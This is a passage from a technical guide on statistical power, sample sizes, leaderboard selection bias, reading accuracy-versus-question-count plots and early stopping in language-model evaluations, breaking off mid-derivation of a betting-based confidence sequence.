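If the difference between two systems' scores isn't significant, the systems may be about equally good, or the evaluation may have had too few questions to tell them apart. Statistical power is the probability that an evaluation will give a significant result when the true difference is a given size. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference for which the power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%.

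A result is significant if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. The true difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing δ for this difference and solving for n gives Miller's sample-size formula:

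n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two systems' success rates. σ_A² and σ_B² are the systems' average answer variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers they give per question. If the claim is about a fixed benchmark and both systems answer every question in it, ω² drops out of the formula. The formula assumes that the evaluator tests for significance once, at the end.

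In Miller's first example, ω² is 1/9 and there is no answer noise. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² = 969 questions, which is where the advice to use at least 1,000 comes from. There is a slip in the example, though. Miller assumes success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models, which makes ω² equal to 1/12, not 1/9. The answer should be 727 questions. (A correlation of one third would give 1/9.)

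The second example has 198 questions and an answer variance of 1/6 for each model. Using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With ω² corrected, it falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, so repeated answers help slightly more than Miller calculated.

Low power also distorts the results that do come out significant. If A's true lead in the 200-question example were 2 points, the evaluation would have only about a 12% chance of giving a significant result. The measured lead would have to be about 5 points or more, at least two and a half times the true lead. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card and colleagues found that underpowered experiments were widespread in language processing research, and warned that significant improvements in small samples are likely to exaggerate the true effect or even reverse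 it.

### Estimate how often the systems will disagree

With one right-or-wrong answer per question, the variance in the formula is almost exactly the disagreement rate f, the share of questions that only one of the two systems gets right:

n ≈ 7.85 × f / δ²

The systems in the example disagree on 13% of questions, so detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power takes about 400 questions. The 200-question evaluation had about a 50% chance of detecting such a difference.

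Wang offers a rule for guessing the disagreement rate in advance. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference between two models of similar accuracy was close to the standard error of a single model's score. The disagreement rate is then about p(1−p), where p is the models' accuracy, or 16% at 80% accuracy. Detecting a 3-point difference between two such models would take about 1,400 questions, half as many as if each model answered different questions.

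The rule follows from the Beta distribution that Wang fitted to success rates. Under that distribution, answer noise makes up half of a single score's variance. If two models have the same success rate on every question, the question noise cancels out and the answer noise from the two models adds up to p(1−p). The rule does not hold for multiple-choice tests on which the models do little better than guessing, because their results are then nearly independent and the paired error is closer to the unpaired one.

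Because so much of the remaining noise comes from the answers, repeated answers help more in a comparison than in a single score. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval's 164 problems and typical pairs of models with an accuracy near 50%:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
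| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column shows what the observed difference has to be. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 1.4 times as large.

The gain is greatest for closely related models. Wang used 500 programming tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same model. The paired z was 1.7 with one answer per task and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model). But averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. If one model is right 60% of the time on every true-or-false question and another 61%, enough answers will show that the second is better, even though both would score 100% with a majority vote over many answers.

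Measured disagreement rates are a better basis for choosing the number of questions than a rule of thumb. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it, which stores numbers less precisely to save memory. The median disagreement rate was 12%, more than five times the median difference in accuracy, because most of the answers that changed from right to wrong were offset by others that changed from wrong to right. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracies, the two models got different questions right.

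The formula turns these rates into numbers of questions for 80% power:

| Comparison | Disagreement rate | To detect 2 points | To detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science), median | 4.8% | 942 | 3,768 |
| GSM8K (school maths), median | 7.7% | 1,511 | 6,044 |
| All benchmarks, median | 12.0% | 2,355 | 9,419 |
| MMLU (general knowledge), median | 14.0% | 2,748 | 10,989 |
| All benchmarks, upper quartile | 22.5% | 4,415 | 17,660 |
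| Separate questions for each model, 50% accuracy | – | 9,812 | 39,245 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many questions, since difficulty matters only through its effect on disagreement.

The disagreement rate also depends on how different the two systems are. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice in exactly the same way, and the two runs disagreed on 1.3% of questions. Changing the hardware or software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%, and a 4-bit compressed version disagreed with the original on 12.6%. A milder compression lowered accuracy by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. The loss was clear because the paired standard error was 0.19 points. With the unpaired standard error of about 0.44 points, it would have been borderline.

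A smaller observed gain can be stronger evidence than a larger one. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a 3.0-point gain from one method was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions, because the first method changed far fewer answers.

Even a large benchmark can be too small to distinguish models with similar scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were too small for that benchmark to detect with 80% power.

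Showing that two systems are practically equal requires a different calculation. The evaluator sets a margin, such as 2 points, and tests whether the true difference lies within it. Singh gives 2,164 as the number of MMLU questions needed for 80% power, assuming no true difference. But the formula allows a 20% chance of failure at each end of the margin, so the power is only 60%. Reaching 80% takes about 3,000 questions.

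### Rare failures

Safety tests often compare failure rates of around 1%, where even a large relative improvement is a difference of only a fraction of a percentage point. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that detecting a fall in harmful responses from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes 3,679 adversarial prompts per model for a one-sided test, or 4,670 for a two-sided one. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, has only 23% power for this comparison.

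For small failure rates, the number of prompts per model needed to detect a halving of the rate is about 47 divided by the original rate. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 47,000 prompts per model.

Kaur's numbers assume that the two models' results are independent. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number needed if they tend to fail on the same ones. In the best case, the safer model fails only where the other one also fails, so they disagree on 0.5% of prompts and about 1,600 prompts are enough for the two-sided test. If their failures are unrelated, using the same prompts barely reduces the number needed.

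Putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing the rates of two models. By the rule of three, about 300 prompts without a harmful response are enough to show that the rate is below 1%. A test can therefore be large enough to show that a model is safe to that level but far too small to show that it is safer than its predecessor.

### Picking the best of many systems

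The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems, and so does the chance of a false positive. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed the MMLU scores of nine models. After a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. All three would have been significant in an unpaired test without the correction. A paired test might have confirmed some of them, but the models' answers to individual questions weren't public.

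Dividing the 5% threshold by 36, as one would for many subgroup intervals, raises the 2.80 in the power calculation to about 4.04, which roughly doubles the number of questions needed.

The top score among several systems also tends to overestimate the winner's accuracy. Suppose ten systems all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on its own 100 random questions, which gives every score a standard error of 4 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 86% on average, 6 points too high. With 100 such systems, the winner's score would be more than 9 points too high on average. This happens because picking the highest of several unbiased scores favors systems that were lucky with their questions.

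Shared questions reduce this inflation. An easy set of questions raises all ten scores without helping any system win, so only luck that the systems don't share inflates the winner's score. If r is the correlation between scores, the inflation is multiplied by √(1−r). At a correlation of 0.5, which Wang's rule implies, the winner's score is still about 4 points too high. Reducing the inflation below 1 point would take about 1,900 shared questions, or 3,800 separate ones for each system.

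*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this inflation for the leaders of 14 public rankings by repeatedly resampling the tasks and ranking the models again. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a 50-task benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 systems and 500 tasks, the two leaders both scored 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. The inflation would have been nearly 5 points if all 173 systems had been equally good and their scores independent, but most were far behind the leaders and all were tested on the same tasks.

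Even a 0.9-point difference matters at the top of that ranking. The best score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The best score is also an uncertain estimate. In a simulation of the benchmark where the true scores were known, the winner's score was 1.4 points too high on average. Quadrupling the number of tasks would roughly halve this overestimate.

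Selection can also happen before a score becomes public. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 Llama 4 variants before releasing the best one. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so trying 27 of them inflates the best score less than trying 27 unrelated systems. Depending on how similar the variants are, they count as 5 to 19 independent attempts when calculating the lead needed for significance. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants were tried or how similar they are. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, though, this rarely matters, because Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 leads over the next model down weren't significant even without correcting for hidden attempts.

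A fresh test set removes the selection bias. The evaluator picks the winner on one set of questions and reports only its score on the fresh set. In the example with ten equal systems, the winner's average score would drop from 86% back to 80%. Xu and colleagues did this by randomly splitting each benchmark in half many times. The top model's scores on the half used for selection and the other half differed by an average of 2.4 points across the 14 benchmarks. Some of that gap comes from the smaller test sets, since halving the number of tasks makes the inflation about 1.4 times as large.

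Only the winner has to answer the fresh questions, so the number needed depends on how precise a single score should be. If the developers use the result to choose between systems again, they need another fresh set for the next winner.

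## Read a plot of accuracy against the number of questions

In a plot of accuracy against the number of questions, the line always flattens as questions are added, and it can do so while the score is still several points off. Adding questions until the line stops moving is therefore no substitute for the sample-size formulas.

### Three plots that are easy to confuse

The simplest plot shows the running accuracy, which is the fraction of the first n questions that the system answered correctly, at each n. The questions should be in shuffled order, and a shaded band should show the 95% Wilson interval at each n. One shuffle gives only one of many possible lines, so it helps to reshuffle the saved answers and add perhaps 20 more lines in a faint color.

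To make a plot of subset averages, a program takes the saved answers from a finished evaluation, draws many random subsets of each size without repeats, and plots their average score at each size. The line is flat from the start, because random subsets of any size average out to the score on the full set. It doesn't show how far a single subset's score might be from the full score. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026), which used five subsets per size, the averages could be close to the full result even at the smallest size, but the standard deviation between subsets was larger there than at half the benchmark in all 18 comparisons.

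A plot of the spread uses the same random subsets but shows the standard deviation of their scores at each size. Of the three plots, only this one directly shows how precision depends on the number of questions. Its caption should give the number of subsets per size, because a standard deviation estimated from R subsets has a relative error of about 1/√(2(R−1)), which is 50% for three subsets, 7% for 100 and 2% for 1,000. Drawing more subsets takes almost no compute once the answers are saved, so there is little reason to use fewer than 1,000.

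Subset averages are unbiased only if the subsets are random, so a curve can settle at the wrong accuracy when they aren't. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) plots the accuracy of several detectors on subsets that favor typical items. The curves settle as the subsets grow, but for several detectors the subset accuracy is slightly higher than the accuracy on the full benchmark.

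### Why a flat line proves little

If the running accuracy is p̂ after n questions, the next question changes it by (x − p̂)/(n+1), where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The change can't exceed 1/(n+1) in either direction. At 80% after 100 questions, a correct answer raises the line by about 0.2 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by about 0.8. Every system's line gets smoother as n grows because each question counts for less.

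The movement over a longer stretch follows from the same averaging. Going from n to m questions adds m−n new ones, which make up a share (m−n)/m of the total. The line therefore moves by that share of the gap between the accuracy on the new questions and the accuracy on the old ones. The variance of this gap is p(1−p)(1/(m−n) + 1/n), and multiplying it by the squared share gives:

variance of the movement = p(1−p)(1/n − 1/m)

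The typical movement is the square root of this. For a true accuracy of 50%:

| From | To | Typical movement (points) | Standard error at the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 450 | 500 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 250 | 500 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Over the last tenth of the questions, the line typically moves by only a third of the final score's standard error, however many questions there are. If that standard error is 5 points, the line typically moves about 1.7 points, which is hardly visible on an axis from 0 to 100%, yet the 95% interval still extends almost 10 points to each side. Over the last half of the questions, the typical movement equals the standard error.

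The effect of a lucky start also fades slowly. Suppose a system with a true accuracy of 80% gets 88 of its first 100 questions right and then exactly 80% of the rest. Its running accuracy is 86.7% after 120 questions, 84% after 200 and still 82% after 400. The line falls smoothly towards 80%, so someone who stopped at 120 questions would have seen a steady line that was still almost 7 points too high.

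The table shows the running accuracy over the ten sets of 50 questions from the earlier example, in their original order and in reverse. The true accuracy is 80%.

| Questions | Running accuracy | Reverse order | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82.0% | 80.0% | 5.7 |
| 100 | 78.0% | 82.0% | 4.0 |
| 150 | 80.7% | 77.3% | 3.3 |
| 200 | 80.5% | 77.5% | 2.8 |
| 300 | 81.3% | 79.3% | 2.3 |
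| 400 | 79.3% | 80.3% | 2.0 |
| 500 | 79.8% | 79.8% | 1.8 |

Between 150 and 200 questions, both lines are almost flat, but they are 3 points apart. They meet at 500 questions because both accuracies are then computed from the same 500 answers.

If the questions are independent and in random order, the shape of the line, including how flat it is, adds no information about the true accuracy beyond the final score and the number of questions. This is because, for a given number of correct answers, every order of right and wrong answers is equally likely, whatever the true accuracy. A jagged line and a smooth one that both end at 399 out of 500 have the same confidence interval, 76.1% to 83.1%.

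This applies to an evaluation whose size was fixed in advance. Deciding when to stop by watching the line creates another problem, which needs its own stopping rules.

### An elbow marks no threshold

In a plot of the spread, many people look for the elbow, but its position depends on where the horizontal axis begins and ends, so it is a mistake to read it as the point where more questions stop helping. The spread is proportional to 1/√n, and that curve falls steeply at first and then more slowly at every scale. A common definition puts the elbow at the point farthest from the straight line between the two ends of the curve. This is at about 35 questions on a plot from 10 to 100 questions, and at about 350 on a plot from 100 to 1,000.

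Das, Patwari and colleagues (2026), in *MINCE*, use an elbow rule to shrink benchmarks for slow hardware. They took the saved answers of seven models and drew 10,000 random subsets of each size. For each subset, they recorded the largest gap, among the seven models, between the subset score and the full score. They then took the 95th percentile of these gaps and chose the first size at which the latest step had lowered it by less than 1 point. The steps differed between benchmarks:

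| Benchmark | Questions in full | Step | Chosen size | 95th percentile of the largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 50 | 250 | 4.5 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 100 | 400 | 4.1 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 500 | 1,500 | 2.3 |

The rule gave far more questions for MMLU than for GSM8K and IFEval because the step for MMLU was larger. Adding 500 questions lowers the error more than adding 50 does, so the rule keeps going for longer. The published MMLU errors at 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 questions (2.9, 2.3 and 2.0 points) closely follow the square-root formula with the correction for a limited pool. On that curve, the rule would have given 400 questions for MMLU with steps of 100 and 250 with steps of 50, the same sizes it gave for GSM8K and IFEval.

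Das and colleagues describe the step as a practical choice and show that the sizes are fairly stable when the 1-point threshold changes a little, but they did not vary the step in that check. Their last column is more useful than the elbow because it doesn't depend on the step size. Someone who can accept a gap of 3 points on MMLU can see there that 1,000 questions are enough.

### Subsets of one pool agree too well

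Random subsets of a finished evaluation all come from the same pool of questions, so large subsets overlap. With 600 questions in the pool, any two subsets of 500 share at least 400. Their scores agree mostly because they contain the same answers. The spread between them is the ordinary standard error multiplied by the earlier correction for a limited pool, √((N−n)/(N−1)). For a pool of 600 and an accuracy of 50%:

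| Questions per subset | Spread between subsets (points) | Standard error for the population (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 500 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 600 | 0 | 2.0 |

The plot suggests an error of 0.9 points at 500 questions. That is correct for predicting the score on these 600 questions, as Das and colleagues do for their benchmarks. For a claim about questions of this kind in general, the error is 2.2 points, more than twice what the plot suggests.

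The curve is useful for the wider claim at one point, half the pool, where the spread between subsets equals the population standard error of the full score. In the table, both are 2.0 points. An evaluator who has only a spread plot can therefore read that standard error from the curve at half the pool.

Several benchmark papers use the shrinking spread as evidence that their benchmark is large enough. *MMTS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark on data recorded over time, considers a size sufficient once the standard deviation between subsets of that size falls below 2% of the average score. Any benchmark passes this test if the subsets are close enough to its full size. At an accuracy of 80%, a benchmark with only 100 questions would pass with subsets of 87, though the score on all 100 would still have a standard error of 4 points.

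*Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) tests two models on subsets of 50% to 100% of its questions and concludes that even a much smaller benchmark would be stable. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's accuracy was 3 points on half the questions and 2 points on all of them. Those 2 points can only be answer noise, because every full run uses the same questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard deviation rose from 1 point to 2 over the same range, which mainly shows that three runs per model are too few to measure it.

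Zhou and colleagues also drew subsets from their 99 programming problems to see how much repeated answers could reduce the noise. They warned that large subsets overlap heavily, so the variation between them understates the variation between independent benchmarks.

A spread plot can also hide the effect of clusters. If a program draws questions one by one, the spread follows the ordinary formula even when the questions are strongly related. The earlier reading test had 100 passages with five questions on each, and a true standard error of 2.9 points. Subsets of 250 single questions have a spread of 1.8 points, which is the standard error you get by ignoring the clusters. Subsets of 50 whole passages have a spread of about 2.9 points.

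Subject scores and other breakdowns need their own plots, because they can take more questions to settle than the overall score. In *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, the overall ranking of the systems on 200 of the 496 items had an average correlation of 0.987 with the full ranking. But one of the skills it measures came up in only about a fifth of a typical system's conversations, or about 40 out of 200, and the ranking on that skill took at least 300 items to settle.

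### A case study with 16 African languages

In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026) drew several of these conclusions from a single data set. The task is natural language inference: given two sentences, a model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They tested two models in 16 languages on random subsets of 50 to 500 questions, in steps of 50. They did no training, so the plots show how precise the scores are, not how the models learn.

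The study reports that the spread levels off at about 300 questions, and it advises using at least that many. It also reports that the number of questions at which accuracy "saturates" differs widely between languages, and that small subsets make models look better than they are.

Checking these claims requires the size of the question pool and the number of random subsets drawn at each size. The questions come from AfriXNLI, which Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) created and describe in *IrokoBench*. It has 600 test questions per language, with the three answers equally common. Tiwari and colleagues mention only "several" random subsets per size, but their tables imply three. With 50 questions, each correct answer adds 2 percentage points, so the average of three scores must be a multiple of two thirds of a point. Nearly all the published averages at that size are, such as 33.33%, 34.00%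 and 32.67%.

**The plateau at 300.** The next table averages the published standard deviations for one of the models, XLM-R Large, over the 16 languages. The formula column assumes a pool of 600 and an accuracy of 30%. It also allows for the study's method of calculating a standard deviation from three scores, which gives on average only 72% of the true value.

| Questions | Published spread (points) | Spread expected from the formula (points) | Standard error for the population (points) |
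|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 300 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The spread keeps falling between 300 and 500 questions, by another two thirds, as the formula predicts for a pool that is running out. For the other model, AfroXLM-R Large, it falls from 1.1 to 0.6 points. The standard error for the population falls only from 2.6 to 2.0.

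Tiwari and colleagues define the saturation size as the smallest number of questions at which the average accuracy is within 0.5 points of the average at every larger size tested. For XLM-R Large, it ranges from 200 questions for Shona to more than 500 for Wolof, and they attribute the differences mainly to the languages.

Chance alone would produce differences like these. According to the movement formula, the average of three running accuracies typically moves by about 1 point between 300 and 500 questions and by 0.4 points between 450 and 500. If the program drew fresh subsets at each size, the movement between 450 and 500 would be about 0.8 points. A tolerance of 0.5 points is therefore about as large as the noise, so when a curve meets it depends largely on chance. For Zulu with AfroXLM-R Large, the averages at 300 and 500 questions differ by 0.51 points, and the 0.01 points above the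 tolerance moved the saturation size from 300 to 400.

The rule also gets easier to satisfy towards the end of the range, because fewer sizes remain to compare. At 450 questions, only one comparison is left.

The two models disagree on the saturation sizes, which suggests that the languages don't determine them. Amharic needs 450 questions with one model and 250 with the other, while Shona needs 200 and 400. Across all 16 languages, the correlation between the two models' saturation sizes is about 0.04. Even a correct saturation size would be a poor guide to precision, since Shona's score at 200 questions has a standard error of 3.1 points as an estimate of population accuracy.

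**Accuracy on small subsets.** For Yoruba, the accuracy of XLM-R Large falls from 35.3% with 50 questions to 28.9% with 500. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that small subsets contain too few hard cases, but random subsets of any size have, on average, the same share of hard cases as the full set. The Yoruba average at 50 questions comes from only three subsets and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the fall is less than two standard errors. The Yoruba curve is also one of the more striking of the 32 curves. For Oromo, the same model's accuracy rises from 24.0% to 27.5%.

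The fall in AfroXLM-R Large's accuracy could be sampling noise, even though it appears in all 16 languages, with the average dropping from 38.0% to 32.9%. The questions in every language are translations of the same English ones, and the program seems to have drawn the same questions in each language. In 14 of the 16 languages, the lowest average is at exactly 350 questions, which would be a strange coincidence if the draws were separate. If the draws were shared, the 16 falls are close to being one result repeated 16 times. The average over three shared subsets of 50 questions has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so a difference of 5.1 points is unremarkable.

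A score can settle at the wrong value. With three equally common answers, guessing gives 33%, and both models score at or below that. XLM-R Large probably scores this low because its answers were read in the wrong order. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, tested what appears to be the same version of the model on the same benchmark and got 97.8% for Swahili, where Tiwari and colleagues report 33.1% with 500 questions. Ogunade warns that this model lists its three answers in the reverse of the usual order and that a program which ignores this gives no error message. Reversing the order swaps "follows" and "contradicts" but leaves "neither" in place, so a nearly perfect model would get only the "neither" questions right, a third of the total.

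The 97.8% isn't a fair measure of ability, because the model may have seen the Swahili test questions in training. In the other 15 languages, where that is less of a concern, Ogunade measured an average of 52.3%, compared with about 30% in the study by Tiwari and colleagues. A plot of accuracy against the number of questions can't reveal this kind of fault, because the fault shifts the whole line.

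The study does show how unreliable very small subsets are. For Oromo, the scores of three 50-question subsets had a standard deviation of 13 points. Its advice to report the variation is sound, as long as the reported error is the error for the population, not the shrinking spread between overlapping subsets. Three hundred questions is also a sensible rough minimum, but it isn't a threshold, because the margin shrinks gradually, from 5.7 points with 250 questions to 4.8 with 350.

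### Files that put the easy questions first

Reading the plot this way assumes that the questions are in random order, but many question files are sorted by difficulty, subject or source. For example, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a school competition whose problems are often used as an AI benchmark, and its 15 questions generally get harder from first to last. A difficulty scale in *Less is More Tokens* (2025) rates questions 4 to 6 at level 3 out of 10 and questions 13 to 15 at level 6.

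Suppose a system solves the first ten questions of each 15-question paper and fails the last five, and the evaluator runs two papers in their original order. The running accuracy stays at 100% for the first ten questions, so the line is flat where it is furthest from the final 67%. It then drops to 67% after 15 questions, rises to 80% after 25 and ends at 67% after 30.

The same thing happens without any plot when someone runs only the beginning of a file to save time. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, has an option that limits a run to a number of questions or a range of positions, such as 10 or 10–20, according to UK AISI's *inspect eval*. A separate option shuffles the questions, and a short run should use both. *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting*, a manual page for lm-evaluation-harness, another popular program, says not to report scores from such shortened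 runs as benchmark results. That is good advice for published scores. A shortened run still gives a legitimate estimate if its questions are a random subset, rather than the first 100 of a sorted file, and the score is reported with the number of questions and its interval.

Comparing the accuracy on the first and second halves of the file can reveal order effects in a finished run. If the questions are in random order, the difference between the halves has a standard error twice that of the full score. With 200 questions at 80% accuracy, that is 5.7 points, so a gap of more than about 11 points suggests that the order matters. If it does, shuffling the saved answers repairs the plot, unless the run stopped early and the later questions are missing.

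### A checklist for reading the plot

- **Compare the interval with the target.** Look at the width of the 95% interval at the last question, not at the slope of the line. In the example with 399 correct answers out of 500, the margin is 3.5 points. If the decision needs 3 points, the evaluation is too small, however flat the line is.
- **Plot the spread on logarithmic axes.** An error proportional to 1/√n then becomes a straight line with a slope of −1/2, and the false elbow disappears. If the line bends downward, the subsets are using up the pool, and dividing each value by √((N−n)/(N−1)) undoes the bend. If it levels off, there is a source of error that more questions don't reduce, such as a different prompt wording in each repetition.
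- **Check whether different shuffles agree, but only up to half of the pool.** Beyond that, the lines come together because they share most of their questions. At the halfway point, the standard deviation between them should be close to the standard error of the final score.
- **Keep clusters together.** Shuffle whole passages or templates, and draw subsets in the same way.
- **Look for the missing details.** A caption should state the size of the pool, the number of shuffles or subsets, whether the order was random, and whether the bands show one standard error or a 95% interval.

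## Stop an evaluation early without misleading yourself

An ordinary 95% interval contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time if the evaluator fixes the number of questions in advance and computes the interval once. Many people instead watch the score as the answers come in and stop when the result looks clear. Each look is another chance for the interval to miss the true accuracy, and people who stop this way often do so when it has missed.

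### How repeated looks add up

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data*, did the classic calculation for several kinds of data, including right-or-wrong outcomes. Statisticians already knew that testing again and again raises the risk of a false alarm, but not how quickly. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) lists the risk for two equally good treatments, tested at the 5% level at equally spaced points:

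| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

Ten looks give a false alarm 19% of the time, rather than the 40% expected from ten independent tests, because successive looks share most of their data. An early look shares a smaller fraction of its data with later ones as the evaluation grows. The running accuracies after n questions and after a larger number m have a correlation of √(n/m), which is only 0.32 for 100 and 1,000 questions. Every tenfold increase in the number of questions therefore adds an almost independent chance of a false alarm, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain.

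Language model evaluations have the same problem. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six models with the same true accuracy of 60% on 2,000 questions. It compared every pair with standard tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, at an overall significance level of 5%. Testing once, at the end, wrongly declared some model better than another in 3.3% to 3.6% of runs. Testing 200 times along the way raised this to 30% for the exact McNemar test and 51% for the paired z-test.

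Khosravi and Huo attribute the whole increase to the repeated looks, since both tests were valid with a single look. But that single look came after 2,000 questions, where the normal approximation is good, while the first of their 200 looks came after only ten. If two models disagree on five of those ten questions and all five favor the same model, the difference is already significant under the z-test, although five disagreements will all favor the same model by luck one time in 16. Such early looks probably explain much of the gap between 30% and 51%.

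Exact ties are the worst case. When the models formed three close pairs, with gaps of about 0.4 points, the error rates at 200 looks were 4.6% and 11.7%.

Looking at the score during an evaluation does no harm by itself. Miller writes in *How Not To Run an A/B Test* that peeking is fine for people who can restrain themselves from stopping early. Stopping because the money ran out is also harmless, as long as the score didn't influence the decision.

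### Stopping on width and stopping on a good result

Suppose an evaluator runs 50 questions and stops if the score is above 80%, but otherwise adds 50 more and reports the score on all 100. For a system with a true accuracy of exactly 80%, the reported score is 81.1% on average. It is too high because the evaluator reports a high score on the first 50 questions as it is, but averages a low one with 50 new questions, which tend to bring it back up toward 80%. Fixing the number of questions in advance, at either 50 or 100, would have given an unbiased score.

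The damage is larger for a claim such as "this system beats its target". If the system only just meets the target, a planned 95% interval lies entirely above it 2.5% of the time. An evaluator who looks repeatedly and stops at the first such interval will make the false claim at least 9.5% of the time with ten looks, and at least 18.5% with 100. These rates are half those in the table because half the false alarms are in the system's favor.

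Stopping when the interval is narrow enough does far less harm. A score of 85% has a slightly narrower interval than one of 80%, so a lucky run stops a little sooner. For a true accuracy of 80% and a margin of 5 points, the evaluation stops after about 246 questions, give or take 24. The final score is about 0.2 points too high on average, a tenth of its standard error, which hardly affects coverage.

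This doesn't work with the simple Wald interval, which has zero width after one correct answer, so the evaluation would stop immediately. With the Wilson interval, it takes 35 questions to bring the total width down to 10 percentage points, even if every answer is correct.

### Build a confidence sequence by betting

Evaluators who want to check the score at any time and stop for any reason, including a good result, need a confidence sequence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define this as a sequence of intervals that is valid at all times simultaneously. This means that in at least 95% of evaluations, every interval in a 95% sequence contains the true accuracy.

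Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build such sequences from imaginary bets in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2024). For each candidate value m of the true accuracy, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that m is wrong. After each question, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + b(x − m)

where x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gambler chooses the stake b before seeing the answer, using a positive b to bet that the accuracy is higher than m and a negative b to bet that it is lower. One drops m permanently when its gambler's wealth reaches $20. The values that remain form the interval.

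If m is the true accuracy, x − m is zero on average, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, say 6%, the gambler could quit on reaching $20 and would have at least 0.06 × $20 = $1.20 on average, which is impossible because no quitting rule can make a fair game profitable. The evaluator therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping the true accuracy, however many times they check the results.

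With m = 0.5 and b = 0.5, a correct answer multiplies the wealth by 1.25 and a wrong one by 0.75. If the system's true accuracy is 80%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.8 × ln 1.25 + 0.2 × ln 0.75 = 0.121 per question. To reach $20, it must grow by ln 20 = 3.0, which takes about 25 questions. If 20 of 25 answers are correct, the wealth is 1.25²⁰ × 0.75⁵ = $20.58, and the evaluator can rule out an accuracy of 50%.

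The stake affects only the speed, not the guarantee. For a true accuracy p, the fastest growth comes from b = (p − m)/(m(1 − m)). At p = 0.8, the approximate numbers of questions are:

| Candidate m | Questions with b = 0.5 | Best b | Questions with the best b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 1.20 | 16 |
| 60% | 40 | 0.83 | 33 |
| 70% | 117 | 0.48 | 116 |
| 75% | 13,000 | 0.27 | 428 |

A stake of 0.5 is too large for ruling out 75%, because the losses on wrong answers cancel nearly all the gains.

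The evaluator doesn't know p, but can put an estimate from the earlier answers into the formula for b. A convenient estimate is (correct so far + 1)/(questions so far + 2). The product of all the factors then simplifies, and after x correct answers to n questions the wealth against m is:

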